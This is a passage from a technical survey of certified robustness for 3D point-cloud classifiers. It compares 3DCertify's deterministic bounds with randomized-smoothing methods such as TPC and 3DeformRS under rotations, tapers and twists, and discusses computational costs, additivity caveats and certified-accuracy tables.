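The squares β² and γ² can't be negative, so the first term always has the same sign for a given point. The products α·β and α·γ can have either sign, so they lower the lower bound and raise the upper one. For the point (1, 1, 1) and a range of ±1° for each angle, interval arithmetic gives a band about 0.0016 wide, ten times as wide as the band for ±1° about the vertical alone. The best possible pair of linear bounds is 0.0012 apart, because the function curves that much. Taylor3D's bounds are therefore about 30% looser than necessary, compared with 2% for one axis.

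### The number of pieces

Splitting the range overcomes this looseness for one angle with modest extra computation. With three angles, the verifier has to split each range separately and certify every combination of pieces. The table lists the number of combinations when each range is cut into 2° pieces. The last column assumes 76 seconds per combination, the average Lorenz and colleagues measured for the network analysis of a 64-point cloud with a medium pooling-layer setting.

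| Rotation | Range of each angle | Pieces | Network analysis per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | ±60° | 60 | 1.3 hours |
| Two axes | ±10° | 100 | 2.1 hours |
| Three axes | ±5° | 125 | 2.6 hours |
| Three axes | ±15° | 3,375 | 3 days |
| Three axes | ±60° | 216,000 | 190 days |

Covering every possible orientation would require 180 × 90 × 180 pieces, or 2.9 million, since the middle angle only has to run from −90° to 90°. Checking them would take about seven years for one object. The pieces are independent, so many machines could share the work, and the attempt can stop at the first piece that fails. But the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of angles. Going from 6° to 1° pieces, which settled the last digits for Cohen and colleagues, multiplies the work by 6 for one angle and by 216 for three.

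Lorenz and colleagues use pieces that span 2° in every angle, but the sides need not be equal. Without any splitting, 3DCertify handles a range of ±3° about the vertical for 93.5% of 64-point clouds, so longer pieces in that direction might save some work.

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) avoids the grid for images. It searches along a space-filling curve, a single line that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the parameter box, which turns several parameters into one. The search can in theory settle on a local minimum and give the wrong result that the network is robust, so Cohen and colleagues class the method as unsound.

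### What 3DCertify proved

Lorenz and colleagues compared the certified ratios of their two relaxations with those of two simpler ones, with each angle's range divided into 2° pieces. The first simpler relaxation uses constant bounds on each coordinate. The second refines those bounds with 15,625 splits, using a scheme that Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues devised for images in 2020. Analyzing the network separately for each split would take about two weeks per object, so the scheme presumably refines only the bounds on the points.

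| Axes | Range | Constant bounds | Refined constant bounds | Taylor3D | DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | ±20° | 70.7% | 84.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| z | ±60° | 54.3% | 80.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| z and x | ±5° | 6.5% | 10.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| z and x | ±10° | 3.3% | 4.3% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| z, y and x | ±2° | 1.1% | 1.1% | 69.6% | 72.8% |
| z, y and x | ±5° | 0.0% | 1.1% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

The accompanying text gives the limits as ±5° for two axes and ±3° for three, but the table goes to ±10° and ±5°.

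Widening the range of rotation about the vertical axis from ±20° to ±60° reduces the number of certified objects by only one, out of the 92 that the network probably classified correctly. Training included random rotations about this axis but no tilted objects. Adding a tilt of ±5° about the x-axis still leaves 82 objects certified, and adding the same tilt about the y-axis as well reduces the number to 54.

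The baselines certify very few objects once there is a second axis. Constant bounds certify 50 objects for ±60° about the vertical but only 6 for ±5° about two axes. A tilt moves points in all three directions, which makes the boxes around them larger. Expressing each position as a function of the angles helps far more with several axes than with one.

DeepG3D certifies three more objects than Taylor3D at ±2° about three axes, which is consistent with the mixed terms making Taylor3D's bounds looser. At ±5° they certify the same number. Both methods split the range into 2° pieces, and the objects that Taylor3D narrowly misses at ±2° may be ones that neither method can certify over the wider range.

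Lorenz and colleagues also certified part segmentation for rotations about the vertical. Their network takes 64 points as input and reaches an intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and true parts) of 0.82. DeepPoly couldn't handle the network's layers that take input from several earlier layers, so the team had to write new bounds for those layers. They split the rotation range into pieces 5° wide. The percentages are shares of the correctly labelled points.

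| Range about z | Constant bounds | Refined constant bounds | Taylor3D | DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5° | 44.1% | 50.5% | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| ±10° | 32.2% | 46.5% | 95.6% | 95.7% |

At ±10°, that leaves about three points unproven in an average 64-point object. The figures involve only one angle, so they give little indication of how segmentation would perform under a tilt.

### The same network at ±1.5° and at ±5°

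Lorenz and colleagues also certified three-axis rotations without splitting. Both relaxations certified 73.9% of objects for ±1° about each axis and 8.7% for ±1.5°.

A proof for ±5° also covers every rotation within ±1.5°, so the 54 objects (58.7%) that 3DCertify certified at ±5° with splitting are also robust at ±1.5°. The unsplit run at ±1.5° certified only 8 objects. On the same test objects, at least 46 of its failures are therefore cases where the network is robust but the method could not prove it.

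Loose bounds on the moved points don't explain the difficulty. DeepG3D gets close to the best possible linear bounds, but it certified no more objects than Taylor3D at either range. Taylor3D takes 7 to 9 milliseconds, and DeepG3D takes about 400. Both use a single pair of linear bounds, so neither can remove the error caused by curvature, but that error is small. For a point on the unit sphere with equal coordinates, the gap between Taylor3D's bounds at ±1.5° is about 0.002.

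That leaves the network analysis as the source of the difficulty, probably because turning about three axes lets each neuron's value vary more. Over a small box of angles, a neuron's value is roughly linear, so its range is the sum of three contributions, one for each angle. If the neuron is equally sensitive to all three, a range of ±1.5° for each spreads its value as far as ±4.5° would for one. A wider spread leaves more ReLUs and pooled features that the verifier can bound only loosely. The distance points move doesn't explain the difficulty, because three turns of up to 1.5° move a point on the unit sphere by at most 0.046. A single 3° turn moves it by up to 0.052, yet 3DCertify certifies 93.5% of objects for that turn without splitting the angle range. Training may add to the difficulty, since the network wasn't trained to ignore tilts.

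This also explains why splitting works so well. The unsplit ±1° range is the central piece of the 125 that make up ±5°. 3DCertify certifies 68 objects on that piece, and 54 of them on the other 124 pieces as well. Once the pieces are small enough, tilting the object a few degrees further makes certification only slightly harder. With pieces 1° wide along each axis, 3DCertify might certify some of the remaining 38 objects, but it would need 1,000 pieces per object instead of 125.

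Narrower pieces can't help where rotation actually changes the network's answer. Zhao and colleagues' pure-rotation attack fooled their PointNet on 98.2% of objects at ±22.5°, and a network with the same upright training as 3DCertify's would probably do little better. Checking the 216,000 pieces for ±60°, which takes 190 days, would then mostly confirm that no proof exists. A wide three-axis certificate needs a network that classifies tilted objects correctly.

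### What "±5°" means for three axes

The angles α, β and γ are Euler angles, which describe a rotation as three successive turns about fixed axes. Limiting each to ±5° gives a cube of rotations. Any rotation can also be described by a single axis and a single angle, because any sequence of rotations is equivalent to one rotation about some axis. Limiting that single angle to 5° and allowing any axis gives a ball of rotations.

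Angles about different axes don't simply add. Chu and colleagues give the formula for the combined angle θ3 of two turns by θ1 and θ2 about the unit axes k1 and k2:

cos(θ3/2) = cos(θ1/2)·cos(θ2/2) − sin(θ1/2)·sin(θ2/2)·(k1·k2).

When two turns are about the same axis, the dot product of their unit axes is 1 and their angles add. For a 10° turn about x followed by a 10° turn about y, the dot product is 0 and the total rotation is 14.1° instead of 20°.

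The angle of any rotation matrix R is arccos((trace(R) − 1)/2), where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, so the largest rotation in a cube of Euler angles is the one with the smallest trace. Chu and colleagues show that, when each Euler angle lies within ±φ, the smallest trace occurs at a corner of the cube and equals 3·cos²φ − sin³φ. For φ = 5°, the smallest trace is 2.9766 and the largest angle is arccos(0.9883), or about 8.8°. They also prove a simpler upper bound on the angle of 2φ, here 10°, which holds up to φ = 90°.

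A certificate for "±5° about three axes" covers some rotations of almost 9°. It also covers every rotation of up to 5° about any axis, since none of these has an Euler angle above 5°. The certified set is a cube in Euler angles, and its volume is nearly twice that of the set of all rotations of up to 5°. The set of all rotations of up to 10° has about four times the volume of the cube.

The difference affects how to read Chu and colleagues' results for smoothed classifiers. They report a certified accuracy of 69.2% both for the ±5° cube and for rotations of up to 10° about any axis. They evidently certified the 10° ball and counted the result for the cube inside it, so the figure for the cube is probably an underestimate. Their 78.5% figure for "5°" is for the smaller 5° ball, so comparing it with 3DCertify's result for ±5° would unfairly favor smoothing. Zhao and colleagues' attack limits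 apply to each of the three angles separately, so their ±5.6° describes the same kind of cube as 3DCertify's ±5°.

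## Statistical certificates: randomized smoothing over transformations

The deterministic proofs lose most of their precision inside the network. Randomized smoothing avoids this because its guarantee depends only on the network's majority vote over randomly transformed copies of the object, so the method works for any architecture and any number of points.

### From a vote to a radius

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed the standard version in 2019 for random noise on the pixels of an image. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) describes its steps. The steps below are for a chair turned about the vertical axis by a random angle, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 10°.

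1. Turn the chair by a small number of random angles, say 100, and note the most frequent label, "chair".
2. Turn the original chair by 1,000 fresh random angles and count the votes for that label. Suppose there are 950. The samples must be fresh because the first batch, having picked the label, would tend to flatter it.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the true share of "chair" votes, since 1,000 samples only estimate it. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard tool for such counts, gives 92.5% at 99.9% confidence.
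4. Calculate the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(0.925) = 1.44σ = 14.4°. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

The majority answer then stays "chair" for every turn of up to 14.4° in either direction. If the lower bound in step 3 is 50% or less, the method abstains.

To see why the radius holds, suppose the chair is turned by an angle α before the classifier receives it. The classifier still adds random angles, so the total angles spread around α instead of 0. In the worst case, the network is right at every angle below some cut-off and wrong at every angle above it. Since 92.5% of the original angles gave the right answer, the cut-off lies at 1.44σ. After the turn, the share of angles below the cut-off is Φ(1.44 − α/σ), which falls to one half when α = 1.44σ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, any other arrangement of right and wrong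 angles with the same original share leaves at least as many correct votes.

The general formula uses a lower bound pA on the share of the winning class and an upper bound pB on the share of the runner-up:

radius = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Setting pB = 1 − pA is always safe and simplifies the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). The sample size limits this radius. If all 1,000 votes agree, the lower bound on pA is 99.3% and the radius is 2.46σ. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius is 3.20σ. A wider certificate therefore needs a larger σ, but the stronger random changes also make the network wrong more often.

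### Why noise on the coordinates does not cover rotation

The most direct way to apply randomized smoothing to a point cloud is to add independent normal noise to every coordinate. The radius then limits the ℓ2 norm of the shift, which is the square root of the sum of squared coordinate changes over the whole cloud. Any rotation also shifts the points, so a large enough radius would cover it.

Certified ℓ2 radii are too small to cover rotations of even a few degrees. A turn of 5° moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by 2·sin(2.5°) = 0.087. If all 64 points of a cloud lie that far out, the cloud moves an ℓ2 distance of √64 · 0.087 = 0.70. If they are spread evenly over the unit sphere, it moves 0.57. Chu and colleagues certified 70.8% of 64-point clouds at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, a radius that covers turns of less than 1°.

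More points make this worse, because the distance a rotation moves the cloud grows with √N while the certified radius depends only on σ and the vote. A 5° turn of 1,024 points can move the cloud by 2.8. Certifying that distance with 1,000 unanimous votes would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 on every coordinate. The cloud's own radius is 1, so that much noise would make the object unrecognisable.

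Larger ℓ2 radii are possible, but they reduce accuracy. Fischer and colleagues labelled the parts of ShapeNet objects with 2,048 points each. They took a separate vote for every point, and the classifier could abstain where the vote was close. Their method gave 62% of the points a correct, certified label at a radius of 0.17, and 41% at a radius of 0.41. Both radii are far smaller than the ℓ2 distance that a 5° rotation can move such a cloud, which is almost 4.

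*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) introduced FreqCert, which certifies against ℓ2 shifts without using noise. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and decomposes the resulting graph into patterns that vary slowly or rapidly over the shape. It then assigns each point to the frequency at which it is most pronounced, draws 32 overlapping subsets of 128 points that each favour one band of frequencies, classifies every subset and takes the majority vote. On ModelNet40 it certified some objects for radii of up to 0.12, while ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified nothing beyond 0.02 in the same experiment.

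That comparison is probably unfair to smoothing, since Chu and colleagues certified 77.3% of 256-point clouds at 0.1 with ordinary coordinate noise. The baseline network may not have been trained on noisy clouds. FreqCert's own certificates also have a problem, because the formula for the radius contains the frequencies of the points and the overlap between subsets, but nothing about the network. A small shift can move the points without changing which subsets they belong to, and a sufficiently sensitive network would then change its answers. The theorem, and therefore the 0.12, needs an extra assumption about the network's stability.

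Zhou and colleagues also define robustness by how far each point may move, but their theorems bound the shift of the whole cloud. With 1,024 points, a whole-cloud shift of 0.12 allows only 0.004 per point if all of them move equally. Even if the certificates are valid, a radius of 0.12 covers rotations of only about 0.2°.

### Additive transformations: noise on the angle itself

The chair example avoids the problem by adding noise to the angle, a single number, instead of to 192 coordinates. This works because turns about one axis add up. Chu and colleagues call a transformation additive if

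f(f(P, a), b) = f(P, a + b)

for every cloud P and all parameters a and b. A rotation about the vertical by 10° and then by 20° is a rotation by 30°. Shears and twists add in the same way, because the amount by which they shift or turn a point is proportional to its height, which they leave unchanged.

For these three transformations, the radius formula applies directly to the parameter and does not depend on the number of points. If the vote is unanimous, a 5° certificate needs a σ of about 2°, whether the cloud has 64 points or 100,000.

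A combination of a rotation and a twist about the same axis is additive in both parameters. Each can have its own standard deviation, and the certificate then covers all pairs with

√((α₁/σ₁)² + (α₂/σ₂)²) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ₁ = 10° for the rotation and σ₂ = 20° for the twist, a 10° rotation combined with a 20° twist gives √2 ≈ 1.41 on the left side of the inequality. The vote of 950 out of 1,000 gives 1.44 on the right, so the certificate just covers this combination.

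The classification of transformations comes from work on images. *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing, 2020) contains the general theorems behind TPC. It used the term "resolvable" for transformations whose repeated application yields another member of the same family, which Chu and colleagues call composable. *GSmooth* (2022), another image method, criticises earlier smoothing methods for being limited to simple transformations with this property. Tapering is a 3D transformation without it.

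### Tapering: a grid of certified balls

Tapering by α and then by β multiplies the horizontal coordinates by

(1 + αz)(1 + βz) = 1 + (α + β)z + αβz².

Because of the z² term, the result is not a taper of the original object. Chu and colleagues call such transformations indirectly composable, because any two tapered versions of an object still differ by a shift of its points. They therefore return to adding noise to the coordinates, but use it only to cover short distances.

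The method tapers the cloud by each of M + 1 evenly spaced parameters between −R and R, then smooths the classifier's prediction on each tapered cloud by voting over copies with coordinate noise. Each vote gives an ℓ2 ball around that tapered cloud within which the smoothed prediction can't change. If the balls cover all the tapered clouds between neighbouring grid parameters, and the same class wins every vote, the certificate holds for the entire range.

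Two tapers θ and θⱼ put a point at positions that are |θ − θⱼ|·|z|·√(x² + y²) apart. Inside the unit sphere, |z|·√(x² + y²) is at most ½, because the squares of the two factors add up to at most 1. The whole clouds are therefore at most √N·|θ − θⱼ|/2 apart. Neighbouring grid parameters are 2R/M apart, so every θ lies within R/M of one of them. The balls are large enough if, at every grid point j,

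σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pAⱼ) − Φ⁻¹(pBⱼ)) ≥ R√N / (2M).

The left side is the certified ℓ2 radius. For a radius of 0.1, M must be at least 5R√N. The last column is based on the 10,000 samples per grid cloud that Chu and colleagues use for non-additive transformations.

| Taper range | Points | M needed for ℓ2 radius 0.1 | Grid clouds | Network runs per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 | 64 | 8 | 9 | 90,000 |
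| ±0.2 | 1,024 | 32 | 33 | 330,000 |
| ±0.5 | 64 | 20 | 21 | 210,000 |
| ±0.5 | 1,024 | 80 | 81 | 810,000 |

With σ = 0.1, a radius of 0.1 requires a winning share of at least 84.1% at every grid cloud. Each of the M tests runs at a confidence of 1 − 0.001/M, so the chance that any of them errs is below about 0.1%.

With one parameter, certifying a cloud with sixteen times as many points takes only four times as many grid clouds, so the small ℓ2 radius is not much of an obstacle. The bound is also somewhat pessimistic. For points spread evenly over the unit sphere, the true distance between two tapered clouds is about 27% smaller than the bound.

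The grid is necessary only because of the formula chosen for tapering. If the horizontal coordinates were multiplied by e^(θz) instead of 1 + θz, the parameters of two successive tapers would add exactly, and noise on θ alone would suffice. At the top of the unit sphere (z = 1) with θ = 0.2, the two factors are 1.221 and 1.2, so the shapes are nearly the same.

Combined transformations need a grid over all their parameters. For a taper of ±0.2 combined with a rotation of ±1° on 64 points, the corresponding condition at radius 0.1 requires M = 104 (the grid spacing is 2/M) and about 40 grid clouds. Adding a twist of ±20° increases the requirement to about 2,700 grid clouds and 27 million network runs.

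### General rotation: a grid over axes and angles

General rotation is composable but not additive, since two rotations always combine into one but their angles don't simply add. In principle, smoothing could still apply random rotations and compare their distribution with the one for an object that has already been rotated. Chu and colleagues found the second distribution too complicated to work with, so they again use coordinate noise and a grid.

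The grid covers both the axis and the angle of the rotation. It has M angles between 0 and R. The axes lie on about πM circles of latitude on the sphere, with up to 2πM axes on each circle and fewer near the poles. This gives roughly 4πM² axes and 4πM³ rotations in total.

Every rotation of up to R must lie near a grid rotation. If a rotation by θ′ separates the two, the clouds are at most θ′·‖x‖ apart, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared coordinates and is at most √N. The grid spacing limits θ′ to √2·πR/(4M), so the condition becomes

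σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pAⱼ) − Φ⁻¹(pBⱼ)) ≥ √2·π·R·‖x‖ / (4M).

For rotations of up to 10° (R = 0.175 radians), 64 points and an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, M must be at least 16 when ‖x‖ is at its maximum of 8. The grid then contains about 51,000 rotations, and taking 10,000 samples for each requires 515 million network runs per object. With 1,024 points, M rises to 63 and the grid grows to 3.1 million rotations.

These are worst-case figures. Chu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of the bound in practice, which removes about a quarter of the grid. Most points of a real object also lie well inside the sphere, and if ‖x‖ is half its maximum, the grid shrinks to an eighth of its size. Doubling the ℓ2 radius has the same effect, so a network that tolerates strong noise takes much less computation to certify. The computation still grows with the cube of the angle, as it does when 3DCertify splits three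 angles into pieces.

Linear maps are also composable but not additive, and for them Chu and colleagues did find a direct method. They write the map as I + A, where I is the identity and A is a 3 × 3 matrix, and add normal noise to the nine entries of A. Applying I + A and then I + B gives I + A + B + BA. The product BA stretches the noise slightly, so they lower the winning share from pA to a smaller value p̃A that allows for the stretching. The certificate covers every A whose entries have a root sum of squares of at most

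σΦ⁻¹(p̃A) / (1 + σΦ⁻¹(p̃A)).

Rotations are linear maps, so this certificate covers small ones without a grid. For a rotation by θ about any axis, the entries of the rotation matrix minus the identity have a root sum of squares of 2√2·sin(θ/2). A radius of 0.1 therefore covers all rotations up to about 4.1°, and 0.2 covers all rotations up to about 8.1°.

Each of these certificates applies only to a particular smoothed classifier. The classifier certified for rotation about the vertical is smoothed with random angles, the one for tapering with coordinate noise, and the one for linear maps with random matrices. Chu and colleagues also train a separate base network for each transformation. The taper certificate therefore does not apply to the classifier certified for twists.

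### 3DeformRS: one formula for every deformation

3DeformRS does without grids and treats all deformations the same way. Pérez and colleagues describe each one by the displacement it gives every point, add noise to its parameters and count the votes. Their theorem comes from an image method that Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, introduced. For normal noise, the radius is the familiar one. For noise drawn evenly from −λ to λ, which they use for rotations, the certificate is

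|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … ≤ λ·(pA − pB),

where the δs are the changes in the parameters. For three angles, this limits the sum of their sizes, so a radius of 15° covers ±5° about each axis.

This formula understates the certificate when smoothing covers every rotation about one axis. With λ = 180°, every angle is equally likely, and rotating the object beforehand doesn't change that. The vote shares are the same at every orientation, so the true certificate is ±180° whenever one class leads. For vote shares of 90% and 10%, the formula gives only 144°.

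Pérez and colleagues try up to 18 noise levels, with 1,000 samples for each, and report the largest radius found for each object. Each noise level defines a different classifier, so the certified ranges look better than those of any single classifier they could deploy. Someone who receives a rotated chair doesn't know which level was best for the upright chair. Taking the best of 18 tests could also raise the failure probability from 0.1% to as much as 1.8%.

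### When a parameter shift is not a moved input

By the theorem behind 3DeformRS, the majority answer does not change if the classifier draws its random parameters around δ instead of zero, always starting from the original cloud P. That is, the votes on f(P, ε) and the votes on f(P, δ + ε) have the same majority, where ε is the noise.

An attacker or a tilted scanner moves the cloud before the classifier receives it. The classifier has no access to P, so it applies its noise to the moved cloud f(P, δ) and votes on f(f(P, δ), ε). The theorem covers the moved cloud only if the transformation is additive, so that f(f(P, δ), ε) = f(P, δ + ε).

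*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) makes additivity an explicit condition of its theorem. The condition fails for images, because rotating an image by 10° and then back by 10° blurs it, and the paper calls the plain method only a heuristic defence in such cases. Pérez and colleagues argue that, for point clouds, certifying the transformation's parameters is equivalent to certifying the input, since the networks read only the points' positions. They demonstrate this with independent shifts of every point, which are additive, but the demonstration doesn't carry over to the other deformations.

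| Transformation | Result of applying it twice | What the 3DeformRS theorem proves |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation about one axis, shear, twist, shift | Same transformation, parameters add | Robustness to the moved object |
| Rotation about two or three axes | Another rotation, angles do not add | Robustness to a shift in the noise |
| Affine map | Another affine map, with an extra product | Robustness to a shift in the noise |
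| Taper | Not a taper | Robustness to a shift in the noise |

An extreme example shows that the difference matters. Suppose a network labels a cloud "vase" if it is an exact taper of one particular vase, and "lamp" otherwise. The network labels every random taper of the original vase "vase", so the vote is unanimous and 3DeformRS issues its largest possible certificate. If the vase is tapered slightly before the classifier receives it, each random taper is applied to an already tapered vase. This produces the z² term, and the network labels the result "lamp" practically every time. The certificate is therefore wrong for almost every taper in its range.

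Real networks respond more gradually, and the shapes differ only slightly. Two successive simple tapers of 0.2 scale a point at height 0.5 by 1.21, while one taper of 0.4 scales it by 1.20. The two-parameter taper in 3DeformRS adds another discrepancy because one parameter is squared. If the object already has both parameters at 0.2 and the noise adds −0.2 and 0.2, the scale is 1.23, while the theorem assumes 1.20. The taper certificates are therefore probably right for most objects, but they are not proofs.

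For rotations about several axes, the discrepancy grows with the angles. Suppose the object arrives turned by 10° about z, and the noise turns it by 10° about x. The formula Pérez and colleagues use always applies the x-rotation first, so the theorem assumes the opposite order. The two orders give orientations 1.7° apart, or 15° apart if both angles are 30°. The gap is roughly proportional to the product of the two angles, so a certificate for a few degrees is likely to be nearly correct, but one for 30° could be far off. For three-axis rotation on ModelNet40, Pérez and colleagues report average certified radii of 0.21 to 0.34 radians (12° to 19°), depending on the network.

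Linear maps allow a direct comparison, because TPC (Chu and colleagues) accounts for the extra product and 3DeformRS (Pérez and colleagues) does not. With σ = 0.1 and a winning share of at least 99%, the 3DeformRS formula gives a radius of 0.23 and the TPC formula gives about 0.13. The true radius may be larger, since TPC uses a worst-case bound for the stretched noise, but only 0.13 is proved.

Alfarra and colleagues describe three earlier geometric certificates, including the 2020 one by Fischer, Baader and Vechev, as not directly comparable with theirs "due to a different threat model". Their attacker chooses the parameters of a deformation of a given image. Their guarantee is useful where the system applies the deformation itself, for example to protect against a miscalibrated source of random angles. It is less useful for a robot that finds a chair already lying at an angle.

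The direct comparison between 3DeformRS and 3DCertify avoids the problem. Pérez and colleagues compared the two methods only on deformations with a single parameter, because the methods limit multiple parameters in different ways. Each rotation they compared is about one axis.

### Three angles in part segmentation, and two ways to repair the proof

The same gap appears in an appendix to the 2021 segmentation paper. Fischer and colleagues describe a three-dimensional rotation by three angles, add normal noise to all three and apply their 2020 theorem. For σ = 0.25 they report a radius of 0.17 radians (about 10°) with 61% of the points correctly labelled, and for σ = 0.125 a radius of 0.085 radians (about 5°) with 69%. The theorem requires additivity, but composing three-dimensional rotations does not generally add their angles, so the same caveat applies to these figures as to the three-axis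 results of 3DeformRS. The ℓ2 certificates in the main text are unaffected.

A method in the 2020 paper could possibly be adapted to repair this for rotated points. For images, Fischer and colleagues calculate how far apart the twice-rotated and once-rotated images can be, then add pixel noise to make the classifier robust to that distance. For the pair of 10° turns above, a 64-point cloud would need an ℓ2 radius of up to 0.24 to account for the 1.7° difference. For two 5° turns, it would need about 0.06, which existing ℓ2 certificates can achieve. A full proof would have to cover all combinations of three angles, including the largest angles the noise is likely to produce.

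Another repair is to draw the random rotations uniformly from the set of all rotations. Turning the object beforehand then doesn't change the distribution of rotated inputs, so the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every orientation. A certificate for all rotations needs only a lower bound above 50% on the winning class's probability, with no grid or radius. Fischer and colleagues come close to this in the 2021 appendix, where they suggest choosing σ large enough to cover every angle. With their threshold of 75%, σ would be about 460°, which makes each angle nearly uniform around the circle. But drawing the three angles uniformly produces too many rotations with the middle angle near ±90°, so the rotations themselves are not uniform and the gap remains.

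If rotations are sampled evenly, the network must recognise the object in more than half of all possible orientations. Zhao and colleagues' attacks with large rotations suggest that a PointNet trained only on upright objects would rarely manage this. The network would have to train on objects in every orientation, and would lose some accuracy on upright ones.

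## What smoothing certified, and how it compares with the deterministic proofs

Chu and colleagues tested TPC on PointNets with 64 input points, the size used in most of the 3DCertify experiments. For each transformation, they trained a separate network on randomly transformed objects. They also added consistency regularization, a loss term that penalizes predictions that differ between differently transformed copies of the same object. The table lists certified accuracy for each range.

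| Transformation | Narrow range | Wider range | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about z | ±20°: 84.2% | ±60°: 83.8% | ±180°: 81.3% |
| Rotation about any axis | 5°: 78.5% | 10°: 69.2% | 15°: 55.5% |
| Shear | 0.03: 83.4% | 0.1: 82.2% | 0.2: 77.7% |
| Twist | ±20°: 83.8% | ±60°: 80.1% | ±180°: 64.3% |
| Taper | ±0.1: 78.1% | ±0.2: 76.5% | ±0.5: 66.0% |
| Any linear map | 0.1: 74.0% | 0.2: 59.9% | |
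| Rotation about z, then twist | 1°, 20°: 78.9% | 5°, 20°: 78.5% | 5°, 50°: 76.9% |
| Rotation about z, then taper | 1°, 0.1: 76.1% | 1°, 0.2: 72.9% | |
| Rotation about z, then taper, then twist | 1°, 0.1, 10°: 68.8% | 1°, 0.2, 20°: 63.1% | |

For rotation about the vertical axis, extending the certificate from ±20° to the full circle lowers certified accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 randomly rotated copies gives a radius of only 2.46σ, so a ±180° certificate needs a σ of at least 73°. More than a fifth of the copies are then turned more than 90° from the original object, and the network has to recognise nearly all of them.

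Tilts are harder to certify, and certified accuracy falls to 55.5% for rotations of up to 15° about any axis. The linear-map results give a second estimate for small tilts, since a radius of 0.1 covers every rotation up to about 4.1° and a radius of 0.2 covers those up to about 8.1°. The grid method does better, with 78.5% at 5° and 69.2% at 10°, but it may need hundreds of millions of network runs per object, while the linear-map certificate needs a single vote.

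TPC's certified accuracy for rotation about the vertical generally rises with the number of points in the cloud. For ±180°, it rises from 73.6% at 16 points to 84.6% at 512, then dips to 83.8% at 1,024. For ±3°, it reaches 90.5% at 1,024. The certified radius on the angle doesn't depend on the number of points, and PointNets given more points are more accurate and produce larger majorities in the smoothing vote. Accuracy may not rise in the same way for tapering and general rotation, because their certificates need finer grids for larger clouds. TPC's published figures for both use only 64 points.

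### Part segmentation

On 64-point objects, Chu and colleagues' method, TPC, certified the correct label for 87.8% of points under rotations of ±5° about the vertical and 86.1% under ±10°. They convert 3DCertify's results to 85.7% and 84.8%, so the two methods are nearly equal. TPC also certified 70.8% of points for rotations through the full circle.

Certifying many points at once lowers the confidence that all the certificates are justified. If each of 64 points has its own test at 99.9% confidence, the chance of at least one unjustified certificate can reach 6.4%. Fischer and colleagues correct for this with the Holm method, which tests the points from strongest to weakest evidence, relaxes the threshold at each step and stops when a point fails. Chu and colleagues describe no such correction.

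Fischer and colleagues' three-axis segmentation results, 69% of points at a radius of 0.085 and 61% at 0.17, come from a PointNet++ that also takes the surface direction at each point as input. It was trained with coordinate noise but not specifically for rotation. Without smoothing, it labels 77% of points correctly. The smoothed version abstains on 16% of points at the smaller radius and 26% at the larger.

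The radius limits the square root of the sum of the three squared angles, so 0.085 corresponds to about ±2.8° per axis and 0.17 to about ±5.6°, subject to the earlier caveat about additivity. Lorenz and colleagues certified segmentation only for the vertical axis, so there is no deterministic result to compare with these.

### Four architectures under 3DeformRS

Pérez and colleagues certified four existing networks on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, using 1,024 points per object. The newest network, CurveNet, gathers features along chains of neighbouring points. They summarise the results with the average certified radius, which is the largest parameter change that each certificate covers, averaged over the test objects. By the usual convention, a misclassified object counts as zero. Rotations and twists are in radians.

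| Network and data | Accuracy | Rotation about z | Rotation about x, y and z | Shear | Twist | Taper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 85.9% | 2.64 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 2.48 | 0.50 |
| PointNet++, ModelNet40 | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.66 | 0.81 |
| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 90.0% | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 1.78 | 0.90 |
| CurveNet, ModelNet40 | 93.8% | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 1.51 | 1.09 |
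| PointNet, ScanObjectNN | 71.4% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

PointNet's average certified angle of 2.64 radians (151°) is close to the maximum possible, about 2.70, because no rotation angle exceeds π and PointNet classifies 85.9% of the objects correctly. Nearly every object it recognises therefore has a certificate for almost the full circle. For rotation about three axes, the average of 0.21 radians limits the sum of the three angles, which allows about ±4° per axis if they are equal. The figures for three axes and for tapering are not strict proofs, because the theorem behind 3DeformRS requires additivity, which these deformations lack.

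PointNet is the least accurate of the four networks on ModelNet40 but has by far the largest radius for rotation about the vertical axis. Pérez and colleagues attribute this to its training, since it was the only network trained on objects turned about that axis. On ScanObjectNN, where PointNet trained without augmentation, its radius drops to 0.30. The dataset also changed, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of training.

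TPC's results for CurveNet are better evidence. CurveNet has higher certified accuracy than PointNet for every transformation tested, including 85.4% against 81.3% for ±180° rotations about the vertical and 86.2% against 64.3% for twists of ±180°. Chu and colleagues trained their networks on the transformation they certified, while Pérez and colleagues used CurveNet's official weights, which were trained with only scaling and shifts. CurveNet and PointNet rank in opposite orders in the two studies for rotation about the vertical, which suggests that training matters more there than architecture.

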